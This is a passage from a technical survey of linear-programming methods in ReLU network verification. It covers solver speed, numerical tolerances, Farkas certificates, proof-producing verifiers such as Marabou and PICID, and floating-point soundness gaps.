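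Visiting fewer cells sped up RPM as much as expected from the model. In one example, a learned model of an oscillator, applied ten times in a row, has 33,946 cells. The learned map is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the inputs that lead to a connected target set are also connected. RPM could therefore expand its search only from cells already known to lead to the target. It visited 2,735 cells instead of all 33,946, which cut the time from 16 minutes to one. A larger search, over 93,298 cells of an aircraft taxiing model, took 44 hours.

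### Which solvers do the tools use?

RPM calls GLPK, a free solver. Gaines and Bi used Gurobi, a commercial solver, for the redundancy LPs in their tool, Relucent. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, used the LP methods in MPT, a MATLAB toolbox for working with polyhedra. In Yarbrough and colleagues' tests, Relucent was somewhat faster than RPM on the Stanford Bunny network, at 71.5 seconds, but took 1,212 seconds on ACAS Xu, more than three times as long as RPM. A commercial solver therefore doesn't guarantee a fast search, but these results don't show that GLPK is faster than Gurobi, because the tools differ in much more than their solvers.

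For LPs this small, most of the 0.1 milliseconds probably goes to building the LP, passing it to the solver and checking the answer. With 96 rows and three variables, checking which constraint blocks a pivot takes about 300 multiplications, so ten pivots would take a few thousand operations, or a few microseconds.

Hyperlyve reduces the number of solver calls. For each new candidate cell, it solves one small LP, starting from the previous cell's solution, to find the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the cell. It then passes the cell's constraint rows to Qhull, a program that computes convex hulls.

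The conversion works as follows. Let c be the centre. Each row a·x ≤ d becomes the point a/(d − a·c), and the corners of the convex hull of these points correspond to the facets of the cell. For the all-on cell of the three-neuron network inside the square, the centre is (½, ½):

| Row | Room left at the centre | Point |
|---|---|---|
| −x₁ ≤ 0 | ½ | (−2, 0) |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | ½ | (0, −2) |
| −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 2 | (−½, −½) |
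| x₁ ≤ 1 | ½ | (2, 0) |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | ½ | (0, 2) |

Four of the points are the corners of a diamond, and (−½, −½) lies inside it, so the third row is redundant. The diamond's four sides also give the cell's four corners. One hull computation replaces five redundancy LPs. With m rows and n inputs, though, the hull can have on the order of m^⌊n/2⌋ sides, which is m for three inputs but m⁴ for eight. Yarbrough and colleagues expect LPs to become the better choice as the number of inputs grows.

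On ACAS Xu, Hyperlyve took 8.0 seconds and RPM took 350, making Hyperlyve 44 times faster. Much of the gain probably comes from parallel work. Hyperlyve had 64 cores, so it may have used up to 512 core-seconds, compared with 350 for RPM if RPM ran on one core, as in its own published tests. Hyperlyve can divide each cell of one layer into cells of the next independently, so its workers need no shared list of visited cells. It finished Rejoin's 6.4 million cells in under 16 minutes.

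### The worst case of the simplex method

In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty built LPs on which the simplex method can take exponentially many pivots. With two variables, their construction is

maximise x₂ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and ¼x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − ¼x₁.

The feasible set is a slightly squashed square. One pivot could go from (0, 0) directly to the optimum at (0, 1), but the objective also rises along the longer route through (1, ¼) and (1, ¾), which visits every corner. Each additional variable doubles the number of corners, and there is still a route that visits all of them with the objective rising at every step. Some pivot rules make the simplex method take routes of this kind, whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables.

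With few inputs, the number of corners keeps the number of simplex pivots low. Without ties, the objective improves at every pivot, so the method never visits a corner twice. A three-dimensional polyhedron with m facets has at most 2m − 4 corners, so 96 rows give at most 188. The margin LP has a fourth variable and one extra row, which raises the limit to 4,559. Even visiting every corner would be fast enough for one such LP.

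On larger problems, simplex solvers are much faster in practice than in the worst case. The number of pivots usually grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In Blin and colleagues' verification LPs, for example, Gurobi averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 pivots per constraint.

### Smoothed analysis

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed an explanation for why the simplex method is usually fast in practice. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the LP, and random noise then changes it slightly. If the expected number of pivots is small for every LP the adversary could choose, hard LPs must depend on exact numerical coincidences that the noise removes.

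The best bound of this kind is in Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. They scale the constraints so that each row, including its right-hand side, has length at most 1, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. For small σ, a suitable simplex method then needs on the order of

n^2.75 · (log m)^1.75 / √σ

pivots for n variables and m constraints. Raising the number of constraints from 96 to 1,000 only about doubles this expression, while making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies it by ten. They also prove that no simplex method can depend much less on σ. The result concerns a particular way of choosing pivots. The method adds a random second objective and moves gradually from optimising that objective to optimising the real one.

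Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, doubt that this explains practical speed. Their objections bear on networks to different degrees:

- Most practical LPs are sparse, with fewer than 0.1% non-zero entries, but the noise makes every entry non-zero. Noise on the non-zero entries alone is not enough, because a Klee–Minty problem can stay exponentially hard under it. This matters for LPs with a variable per neuron. It matters less for input-only LPs, whose rows are usually dense.
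- The bound improves as noise increases, whereas solver manuals recommend the most precise data possible.
- Real coefficients are often related, so changing them independently can ruin the problem. In one industrial constraint, random changes of 0.1% made the old solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. The rows of a deep network are also related, since they are built from the same earlier weights.

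Bach and colleagues instead model what solvers do in practice. Solvers accept small constraint violations, typically around 10⁻⁶, and add random perturbations of about that size to the bounds. The paper leaves the constraint matrix unchanged and proves a polynomial bound on the expected number of pivots if the problem is well scaled. The proof still assumes exact arithmetic and the same unusual pivot rule, so it does not cover GLPK or Gurobi exactly as they run.

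### When many hyperplanes meet at a point

A corner in n dimensions is degenerate if more than n constraints hold with equality there. Suppose the third neuron of the three-neuron network has bias 0. Its line then passes through the origin, as the other two do, and any two of the three lines determine the same corner. A pivot can exchange one line for another while the method stays at that corner. These pivots waste time, and under some pivot rules the method can return to an earlier set of constraints and repeat the same steps forever.

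Perturbing the bounds separates the lines. For instance, changing the rows of the all-on cell to

x₁ ≥ −0.000002, x₂ ≥ −0.000001, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −0.000001

replaces the single corner at the origin with two, at (−0.000002, 0.000001) and (0, −0.000001). Pivots now move between distinct points. The weakly redundant third row also becomes a tiny facet, so a search for facets has to ignore differences of this size.

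Some networks are degenerate by design. A Lyapunov function must be zero at the system's equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby. An affine function cannot have such a minimum inside a cell, so the equilibrium has to be a corner. To ensure this, Yarbrough and colleagues place the equilibrium at the origin and set all first-layer biases to zero. In three dimensions, 24 first-layer planes then all pass through the origin, which 2,024 triples of them could describe. But the planes make fewer cells, at most 554 instead of 2,325.

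Degeneracy can make the search return incorrect results as well as slow the solver. In Yarbrough and colleagues' comparison, RPM returned incorrect results on both Lyapunov networks, while Relucent and Hyperlyve completed them. Hyperlyve simultaneously switches all the neurons that share a hyperplane, and rejects a candidate if the largest ball inside it is no bigger than a small tolerance.

### Interior-point methods

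An interior-point method approaches the optimum through the middle of the feasible set. It adds a penalty that grows without limit near each constraint, then gradually weakens it. To maximise x between 0 and 1, for example, it can maximise

x + μ(log x + log(1 − x)).

The best x is about 0.910 when μ is 0.1 and 0.990 when μ is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as μ shrinks but never reaches it. Each step solves a system of linear equations, and the number of steps usually grows slowly with the size of the problem, so the method suits a single large LP.

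An interior-point method suits a long series of related LPs less well. The previous solution can be a poor starting point for the next LP because it lies close to the boundary, where the penalty is steep, and a small change to the constraints can put it outside. Getting an exact corner also takes an extra stage, called crossover. In a boundary search, however, a point away from the corners can help because it usually leaves fewer neighbouring activation patterns to test.

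Sidaway (2024), in *Delta-complete linear programming techniques for satisfiability and numerical optimisation*, built two rigorous solvers for feasibility problems, one using simplex and the other an interior-point method, with ReLU verification as one motivation. The simplex version runs a fast floating-point solver, checks its answer in rational arithmetic, and repeats with higher precision if the check fails. The interior-point version was slower by many orders of magnitude, but this does not imply a similar gap between ordinary floating-point solvers, which lack rigorous guarantees. The simplex version also beat the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc4 on most of the problems derived from LPs, even when it had to be exact.

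### First-order methods

First-order methods, such as the primal-dual method that Blin and colleagues ran on a GPU, need only matrix products. They don't produce exact corner solutions, and they can make little direct use of a basis from an earlier simplex solution. Blin and colleagues point out that an earlier study overestimated the GPU's advantage because it ignored how few pivots the simplex method usually needs when warm-started from such a basis.

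One study compared a GPU method with a warm-started dual simplex method on LPs that help a solver choose its next split. On auction problems with 360 to 1,025 constraints, the GPU was 12 times as fast as eight CPU threads in total. On facility-location problems with roughly 80,000 to 240,000 constraints, it was 489 times as fast.

The result was very different on MIPLIB 2017, a varied collection of mixed-integer problems, where the simplex method on 28 threads was faster than the GPU on all but nine problems. On one of those nine, the GPU took 0.2 seconds and the simplex method took 213 seconds. However, the simplex method stopped after 200 pivots per LP, even if it had not finished. That is acceptable for ranking possible splits, but the timings do not always compare complete solutions.

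### Randomised algorithms for a few variables

When the number of variables is fixed, some algorithms solve an LP in expected time proportional to the number of constraints. Raimund Seidel published a simple one in 1991. It adds the constraints in random order and keeps the best point that satisfies those added so far. If that point also satisfies the next constraint, it remains the best. Otherwise the new best point lies on that constraint's boundary, and the algorithm finds it by solving an LP with one fewer variable.

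Suppose the task is to minimise x₁ + x₂ on the all-on cell inside the square:

1. Using only the square, the best point is (−1, −1).
2. Adding x₁ ≥ 0 rules this out. On the line x₁ = 0, the best point is (0, −1).
3. Adding x₂ ≥ 0 rules that out. On the line x₂ = 0, the best point is (0, 0).
4. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 changes nothing.

At most n constraints determine the best point, and the constraints are added in random order, so the i-th constraint changes the answer with probability at most n/i. Late changes require the most work but are rare. The expected time for m constraints and n variables is on the order of n!·m. With 96 constraints, that is about 600 basic steps for three variables and 3.9 million for eight. The running time of later algorithms grows much more slowly with n.

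Seidel's method returns an exact corner, but its basic form solves each LP from scratch and does not exploit sparse rows. For cells with two or three inputs, its main advantage would be a short program with little overhead. A small custom simplex routine could offer the same advantage and keep warm starts.

### A working rule

A general simplex solver is fast enough if a trial run suggests that the search will finish within the time limit. Otherwise, the table gives the next choice. At 0.1 milliseconds per LP, one core can solve 36 million small LPs in an hour, which is enough for about 370,000 cells at 97 LPs each or 36 million cells at one LP each.

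| Situation | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5 inputs, a few hundred rows, tens of thousands of cells | General simplex solver | Measured: RPM took minutes |
| 2 or 3 inputs, many redundant rows | One LP per cell and a convex hull | Measured as part of Hyperlyve; the separate gain from the hull is inferred |
| About 8 inputs | Count cells in a trial run before choosing | Measured: one network had 734 cells, another 6.4 million |
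| Many related LPs that differ by one row or bound | Simplex with warm starts | Inferred for cells; supported by practice in mixed-integer solvers |
| About 1,000 or more variables, thousands of LPs with one matrix, small errors acceptable | Batched first-order method | Measured on verification problems, with some LPs left unsolved |
| One very large LP | Interior-point method | Inferred from general practice |
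| Exact or rigorous answers | Simplex with checks | Measured by Sidaway for two implementations |

The number of rows matters more when every neuron has its own variable. In Salman and colleagues' tests on image networks, the average time per LP rose with the network's width and depth, and was higher for later layers. An LP for a late neuron includes the neurons before it, so a trial that times only the first few layers will underestimate the total.

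## Can a verifier trust the solver's answer?

An LP solver can return a wrong answer without warning. *Certifying and Repairing Solutions to Large LPs* describes the answers as coming "without any warranty". *Improving the Accuracy of Linear Programming Solvers with Iterative Refinement* notes that most LP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. Solvers also accept a point that violates a constraint by less than a tolerance, typically about 10⁻⁶.

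A solver's errors are usually negligible, but not always. Sidaway cites tests on a family of dense LPs in which the commercial solver CPLEX reported many of the LPs as infeasible, although all of them have solutions. A verifier can still use such a solver safely if it handles doubtful answers correctly and checks any answers its proof depends on.

### A cell thinner than the tolerance

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons whose boundaries almost coincide:

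y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 10⁻⁷).

| Pattern | Inputs | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | ½ |
| on, off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10⁻⁷ | 5·10⁻⁸ |
| on, on | 10⁻⁷ ≤ x ≤ 1 | just under ½ |
| off, on | none | −5·10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the property forbids outputs y ≥ 1. The network violates it, since its output at x = 1 is almost 2. A search starts in the cell (off, off) and crosses x = 0 into the thin cell (on, off). If the program requires a margin above 10⁻⁶, it discards that cell as flat. The thin cell's own outputs are allowed, but the search can reach the violation only through that cell. No other facets remain, so the search ends after covering only the output 0 and wrongly reports that the property holds.

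The opposite error occurs with the impossible pattern (off, on), which requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁷. The point x = 0 violates the second inequality by only 10⁻⁷, so a plain feasibility test accepts it. The search then visits a cell that doesn't exist, which usually only wastes time but can also raise a false alarm. The program can detect a false alarm by running the network on the reported point.

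A search can therefore safely discard a cell only if its best margin is clearly negative, for example below −10⁻⁶. Barrier certificates need this rule even when the search can reach the other cells by another route, because the invariance check depends on the output's slope, which in a thin cell can differ completely from the slopes in neighboring cells. Ren and colleagues require every boundary cell with a full slice to pass this check, because a trajectory can escape through a gap of any width.

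### Deleting a real facet

The redundancy test can fail on the same network. The cell (off, off) has two rows: x ≤ 0, which is a facet, and x ≤ 10⁻⁷, which is redundant. To test the first row, the program loosens it to x ≤ 1 and maximises x. The second row then limits x to 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the original bound of 0 by less than the tolerance. A program that ignores differences this small deletes the facet and keeps the redundant row.

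An upper bound on the output stays valid, but a search now crosses x = 10⁻⁷ and switches only the second neuron, which gives the impossible pattern (off, on). If the program rejects that pattern, it misses the violation again. If it keeps doubtful cells, it can next cross x = 0, reach (on, on) and find the violation there.

A safer test deletes a row only if the optimum falls short of the row's bound by more than the tolerance. Here that keeps both rows but requires an extra visit.

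Whether a solver accepts a point also depends on how the constraints are scaled. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a solver accepts x = 0 for the constraint x ≥ 10⁻⁷, because the violation is only 10⁻⁷. Multiplying both sides by 10,000 doesn't change the constraint's solutions, but it raises the violation at x = 0 to 0.001, so the solver rejects the point. Dividing each constraint by the length of its coefficient vector turns the tolerance into a distance in the input space, so the solver allows the same distance for every neuron.

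### Strict inequalities

LP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, and they couldn't enforce them if they did, because they allow constraints to be violated by a small tolerance. For x ≤ 1, a solver may return x = 1.000001. To ensure x < 1, a program can enter x ≤ 1 − m, where the margin m is larger than the tolerance. If m is 10⁻⁵ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, every accepted point satisfies x < 1.

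The margin also excludes real solutions between 1 − m and 1, so it suits a search for a definite example but not a proof that none exists. To prove that y > τ never happens, the verifier should test y ≥ τ instead. If no input satisfies y ≥ τ, then none satisfies y > τ. The only drawback is that the proof fails when the network's largest output is exactly τ.

Exact SMT solvers can represent x < 1 as x ≤ 1 − ε, where ε stands for a positive quantity smaller than any positive real number.

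### Checking the answers

A claimed counterexample may lie slightly outside the input set, say at x = 1.0000005 when the limit is 1, so the verifier should first move it back inside. It should then run the deployed network on the corrected input, using the network's own arithmetic. If the violation disappears, the verifier has neither a counterexample nor a proof and must continue.

A solver supports a claim that no solution exists with a Farkas certificate, which is a set of multipliers for the constraints. Gokavarapu gives a short algorithm that checks the certificate using exact fractions. It rejects the multipliers if any is negative, if the weighted coefficients do not cancel exactly, or if the weighted right-hand sides do not add up to a negative number. Floating-point weights are fractions, so converting them introduces no error. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural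 Network Verification* (2025) uses the same three tests and a similar set for bounds.

Multipliers from a floating-point solver often fail the second test. For the impossible pattern (on, on, off) of the three-neuron network, the exact multipliers are (1, 1, 1), but a solver might return (0.999999, 1.000002, 1). The weighted sum of the rows is then

0.000001x₁ − 0.000002x₂ ≤ −1.

The variables haven't cancelled, but when both lie between −1 and 1, the left side is at least −0.000003, so the contradiction still holds.

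When constraints conflict only narrowly, small errors in the multipliers matter more. For example, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁷ cannot both hold, but combining them with multipliers 1.000001 and 1 gives 10⁻⁶x ≤ −10⁻⁷. This inequality holds at x = −1, so these multipliers don't prove that the constraints conflict. Rounding both multipliers to 1 gives the exact contradiction 0 ≤ −10⁻⁷.

### Repairing a bound

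The same idea turns approximate dual multipliers into a safe bound. Suppose the LP maximises c·x subject to Ax ≤ d, and each xᵢ lies between loᵢ and hiᵢ. For any λ ≥ 0, let r = c − Aᵀλ be the part of the objective that the multipliers fail to match. Then c·x = λ·(Ax) + r·x, so

c·x ≤ λ·d + Σ max(rᵢloᵢ, rᵢhiᵢ).

Suppose a cell has the rows 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output is y = x₁ + x₂. The exact multipliers are ⅓ and ⅓, and the largest output is ⅔. If the solver returns 0.3333 for both multipliers, the uncorrected bound λ·d is 0.6666, which is too low. A verifier that relied on this bound would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 0.6666, although y = ⅔ at (⅓, ⅓).

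The repair works as follows:

1. Each entry of Aᵀλ is 3 × 0.3333 = 0.9999, so r = (0.0001, 0.0001).
2. Each leftover term can add at most 0.0001, because no input exceeds 1.
3. The safe bound is 0.6666 + 0.0002 = 0.6668.

A program should replace any slightly negative multiplier with zero before computing the sums, and then compute them exactly or round up at every step. The repair works only if every variable with a leftover coefficient has a finite range, and it is weaker when those ranges are wide.

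Marabou's version of the Farkas certificate, which Isac and colleagues use, already includes the repair. It combines equations, so multipliers of either sign are valid, and it uses the variables' bounds to evaluate any remaining coefficients. *Rigorous Linear Programming Techniques for Numerical Abstract Domains* similarly adds rigorous methods to a floating-point solver for program analysis, because exact solvers are slow and scale poorly.

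Blin and colleagues add a safety margin to the approximate bounds from their GPU method. They lower each lower bound and raise each upper bound by

Δ = ε(1 + |primal value| + |dual value|),

where ε is the tolerance. When both values are near 1, Δ is about 3ε. They also require the dual constraints to hold to a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and they replace an old bound only if the new one improves it by more than 10⁻⁴. These precautions make a wrong bound unlikely. They don't amount to a proof, though, because Δ does not multiply the leftover coefficients by the variables' ranges, as the repair does.

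### Rising precision and exact checks

An exact solver could use fractions throughout, but their numerators and denominators tend to grow as the simplex method proceeds, which makes each step slower. A faster approach uses floating-point arithmetic to find the answer and fractions to check it. Monniaux (2009) added such a floating-point phase to an exact decision procedure. Rounding errors in that phase can affect the procedure's speed but not its correctness.

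Iterative refinement is one way to make a solver's answer more accurate. For example, a three-digit solver given 3x = 1 returns 0.333, which leaves an error of exactly 1 − 3 × 0.333 = 0.001. Multiplying this error by 1,000 gives the correction problem 3z = 1, for which the solver again returns 0.333. Dividing that by 1,000 and adding it to the first answer gives x = 0.333333.

Sidaway's method instead raises the solver's precision. It relies on the fact that a corner is determined by its basis, the list of variables that the simplex method solves for there. A solver whose numbers are slightly wrong can still find the right list, and exact arithmetic can then recover the right numbers. For a feasibility problem Ax = b with x ≥ 0, the method does the following:

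1. Set up a first-phase LP that minimises the total violation of the equations.
2. Run the floating-point simplex method with a chosen precision and tolerance, and keep only the basis it returns.
3. Compute the corner and the dual multipliers for that basis in fractions.
4. If the multipliers satisfy the dual constraints and give a positive lower bound on the total violation, answer "unsatisfiable".
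5. If x ≥ 0 and no equation is off by more than δ, answer "δ-satisfiable".
6. Otherwise, try another combination of higher precision and smaller tolerance.

A method is δ-complete if it always stops and correctly answers either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable". "Unsatisfiable" means that the original constraints have no solution, while "δ-satisfiable", as in dReal, means that the constraints have a solution once they are loosened by δ, so both can be true at once. For the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁷, either answer is correct with δ = 10⁻⁶. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the loosened constraints are x ≤ 10⁻⁸ and x ≥ 9·10⁻⁸, which no x satisfies, so only "unsatisfiable" is correct. When the constraints describe a violation, a δ-complete method may report one that doesn't exist but never misses a real violation.

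Sidaway proves that the method stops if the floating-point solver keeps its errors under control and uses a pivot rule that prevents cycling. The program takes some shortcuts here, which could keep it from stopping but can't make its answers wrong.

In Sidaway's tests of a related version for full optimisation, 498 of 564 LPs needed only ordinary 64-bit precision, 63 needed 128 bits and 3 needed 192. Accepting a positive δ can save time. On cplex2, an infeasible LP from a public collection, an exact answer took 0.17 seconds, while a δ-satisfiable answer with δ of about 3·10⁻⁷ took 0.03 seconds. That δ is below the usual solver tolerance, so an ordinary solver could also accept this infeasible problem. On some other problems, δ had to be far too large to be useful. dlinear, described in *Delta-complete SMT solver for linear programming*, continues the program under a similar name.

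### Verifiers that produce proofs

A verification run may solve thousands of LPs, and an error in the code that splits cases can invalidate the result even if every LP is solved correctly. A proof-producing verifier records its whole search as a tree, where each branching point splits on one neuron and each leaf holds a vector of Farkas multipliers. A separate checker confirms that the splits cover every case and uses the multipliers to confirm that every leaf is infeasible. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to trust.

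The tree also contains lemmas about individual neurons. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5. The bound on b doesn't follow from linear constraints alone, so the proof combines Farkas multipliers that prove f ≤ 5 with a rule about the ReLU.

Marabou was the first verifier based on LPs and case splits to produce such proofs. In the experiments in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, its checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves, spread over 16 of 113 queries. The final answers were still correct, but those 16 queries lacked a complete proof.

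Proofs can also use up a computer's memory. Isac and colleagues delete lemmas that no later step uses, then look for others that the proof doesn't need. In their toy network, the contradiction uses a lemma that lowers the upper bound on b₃ from 1 to 0. With the original bound, the left side of the equation is at most −1 instead of −2, which is still a contradiction, so they can delete the lemma.

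The table gives averages per query before and after this minimisation. Proof size is the number of vectors for leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Control certificates (CERSYVE) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s | 87 → 93 s |
| Digit images (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
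| Sentences (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |
| Wine data (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 60.9 → 59.7 s |

On ACAS Xu, 57 of 180 queries originally ran out of their 16 GB of memory. Deleting unused lemmas alone reduced that number to zero and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, though 29 queries then ran out of time.

The checker needs scrutiny as well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) aimed to replace it with an exact one in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents the resulting checker, which *Proof-Carrying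 Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes as the first certified checker for neural network verification. The Imandra checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks.

*PICID*, Marabou's successor, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, checks them with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Carcara has no formal proof of its own correctness, but it is much smaller than the verifier. More than 99% of the proofs passed. On one query PICID gave an unsound answer, and checking the proof identified the steps that might have caused it.

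Most other verifiers produce no such proofs, including the bound propagation tools that win the annual competition. The multipliers these tools compute for each branch already form a dual certificate, which is how *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies the evidence from such methods. A checker could in principle recompute each final bound once in exact arithmetic, but it would also have to confirm the neuron bounds and the lines that enclose each ReLU. *TorchLean* (2026) is building certificate-checked verification in Lean, a proof assistant.

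Marabou and PICID both simplify the network and the property before they start recording the proof. Their proofs don't cover this preprocessing, so an error there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem.

### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Even a perfect proof of this kind applies to a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) stresses that the result of floating-point arithmetic depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a neuron in single precision adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. If it adds them from left to right, the first sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the total is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, the total is 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on different hardware or software.

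Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error. For a pretrained network, they found inputs that a complete verifier had declared safe but that the running network misclassified. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

If the verifier can show that rounding changes the network's output by at most e, a real-number proof of y < τ − e also covers the deployed network. For a sum of n products in single precision, the error is at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and weights of average size 0.1, this bound is about 0.004 for one neuron. Typical errors are much smaller, but later layers can amplify them. The three-neuron network's largest output on the square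 is 3 and its forbidden outputs start at 4, so a rounding error below 1 can't produce a forbidden output there.

Isac and colleagues acknowledge that modelling specific implementations remains an open challenge. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for robustness.
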